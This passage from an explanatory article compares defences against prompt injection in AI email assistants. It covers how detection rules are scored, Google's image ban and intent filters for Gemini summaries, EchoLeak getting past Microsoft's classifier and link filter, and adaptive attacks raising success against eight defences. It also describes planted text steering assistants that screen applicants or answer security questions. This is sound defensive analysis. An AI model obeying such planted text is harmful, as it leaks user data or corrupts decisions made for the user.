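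Bertiger and colleagues score each rule by averaging the share of its alarms that are correct with the share that are both correct and raised by no other rule. Rewarding unique catches makes sense because Yang found that an accurate addition can be redundant. But the score doesn't account for how much a rule catches. For fake voicemail messages, ADÉ's rule found 6 malicious emails and scored 0.92, while the human rule found 304 and scored 0.83.

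They also measured brittleness, meaning how easily an attacker could evade a rule with a trivial change. A rule earns reward points, R, for signs that are hard to change, such as a sender with no history of writing to the company. It gets penalty points, P, for exact matches to things like a web domain, which an attacker can replace in minutes. With constants k and x₀ that set the shape of the curve, the score is

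B = 100 / (1 + e^(k(R/P − x₀)))

A higher score means a more brittle rule. Rules from ADÉ and from the human experts both averaged about 69. However, the score is based on reading the rule rather than testing it against altered attacks, which Bertiger and colleagues leave for later work.

ADÉ's rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 each in computing, and a person still reviewed them. At that price, a company could often replace rules that no longer work well, though it would need several narrow rules to cover what one good human-written rule covers.

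### Guessing at intent or removing a capability

Figueroa's filter for Gemini's summaries relies on inferring intent, so it can miss attacks or flag harmless summaries. Google's image ban blocks external images regardless of who included them, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the email.

Google's other rules include both kinds. Link redaction relies on guessing which links are dangerous. User confirmation stops Gemini from deleting events by itself, but the user then has to guess whether the request is genuine, and may approve it out of habit.

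EchoLeak is the clearest case for removing capabilities. It got past Microsoft's classifier and link filter, but Google says the image ban made Gemini immune to it.

The tests by Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. All eight of their defences were designed either to steer the model or to estimate whether an attack had taken place. They tried three attack methods against each defence, and the adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 cases. For instance, against a defence that showed Gemini examples of attacks, adapting one method raised its success rate from 68 to 98 per cent. Shi and colleagues recommend adding system-level protection with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component.

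Nobody seems to have tested an image ban and an intent filter against the same adaptive attacker. Such a test might only confirm that the ban works wherever the software enforces it, and the Copilot leaks show that enforcing it is the hard part.

Removing a capability also removes its benefits for the user. Few people would miss external images in a summary, but an assistant that could never display a phone number would be useless for the dentist's email. A provenance rule is a compromise: it lets the dentist's number through, and calmer wording doesn't help an attacker get past it.

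Some attacks use only abilities the assistant needs for its job. An assistant that screens job applicants must be able to give a high score, and one that answers security questions must be able to call a vulnerability harmless. In those cases, the operator can only try to keep planted text away from the model or rely on a monitor that may be wrong.
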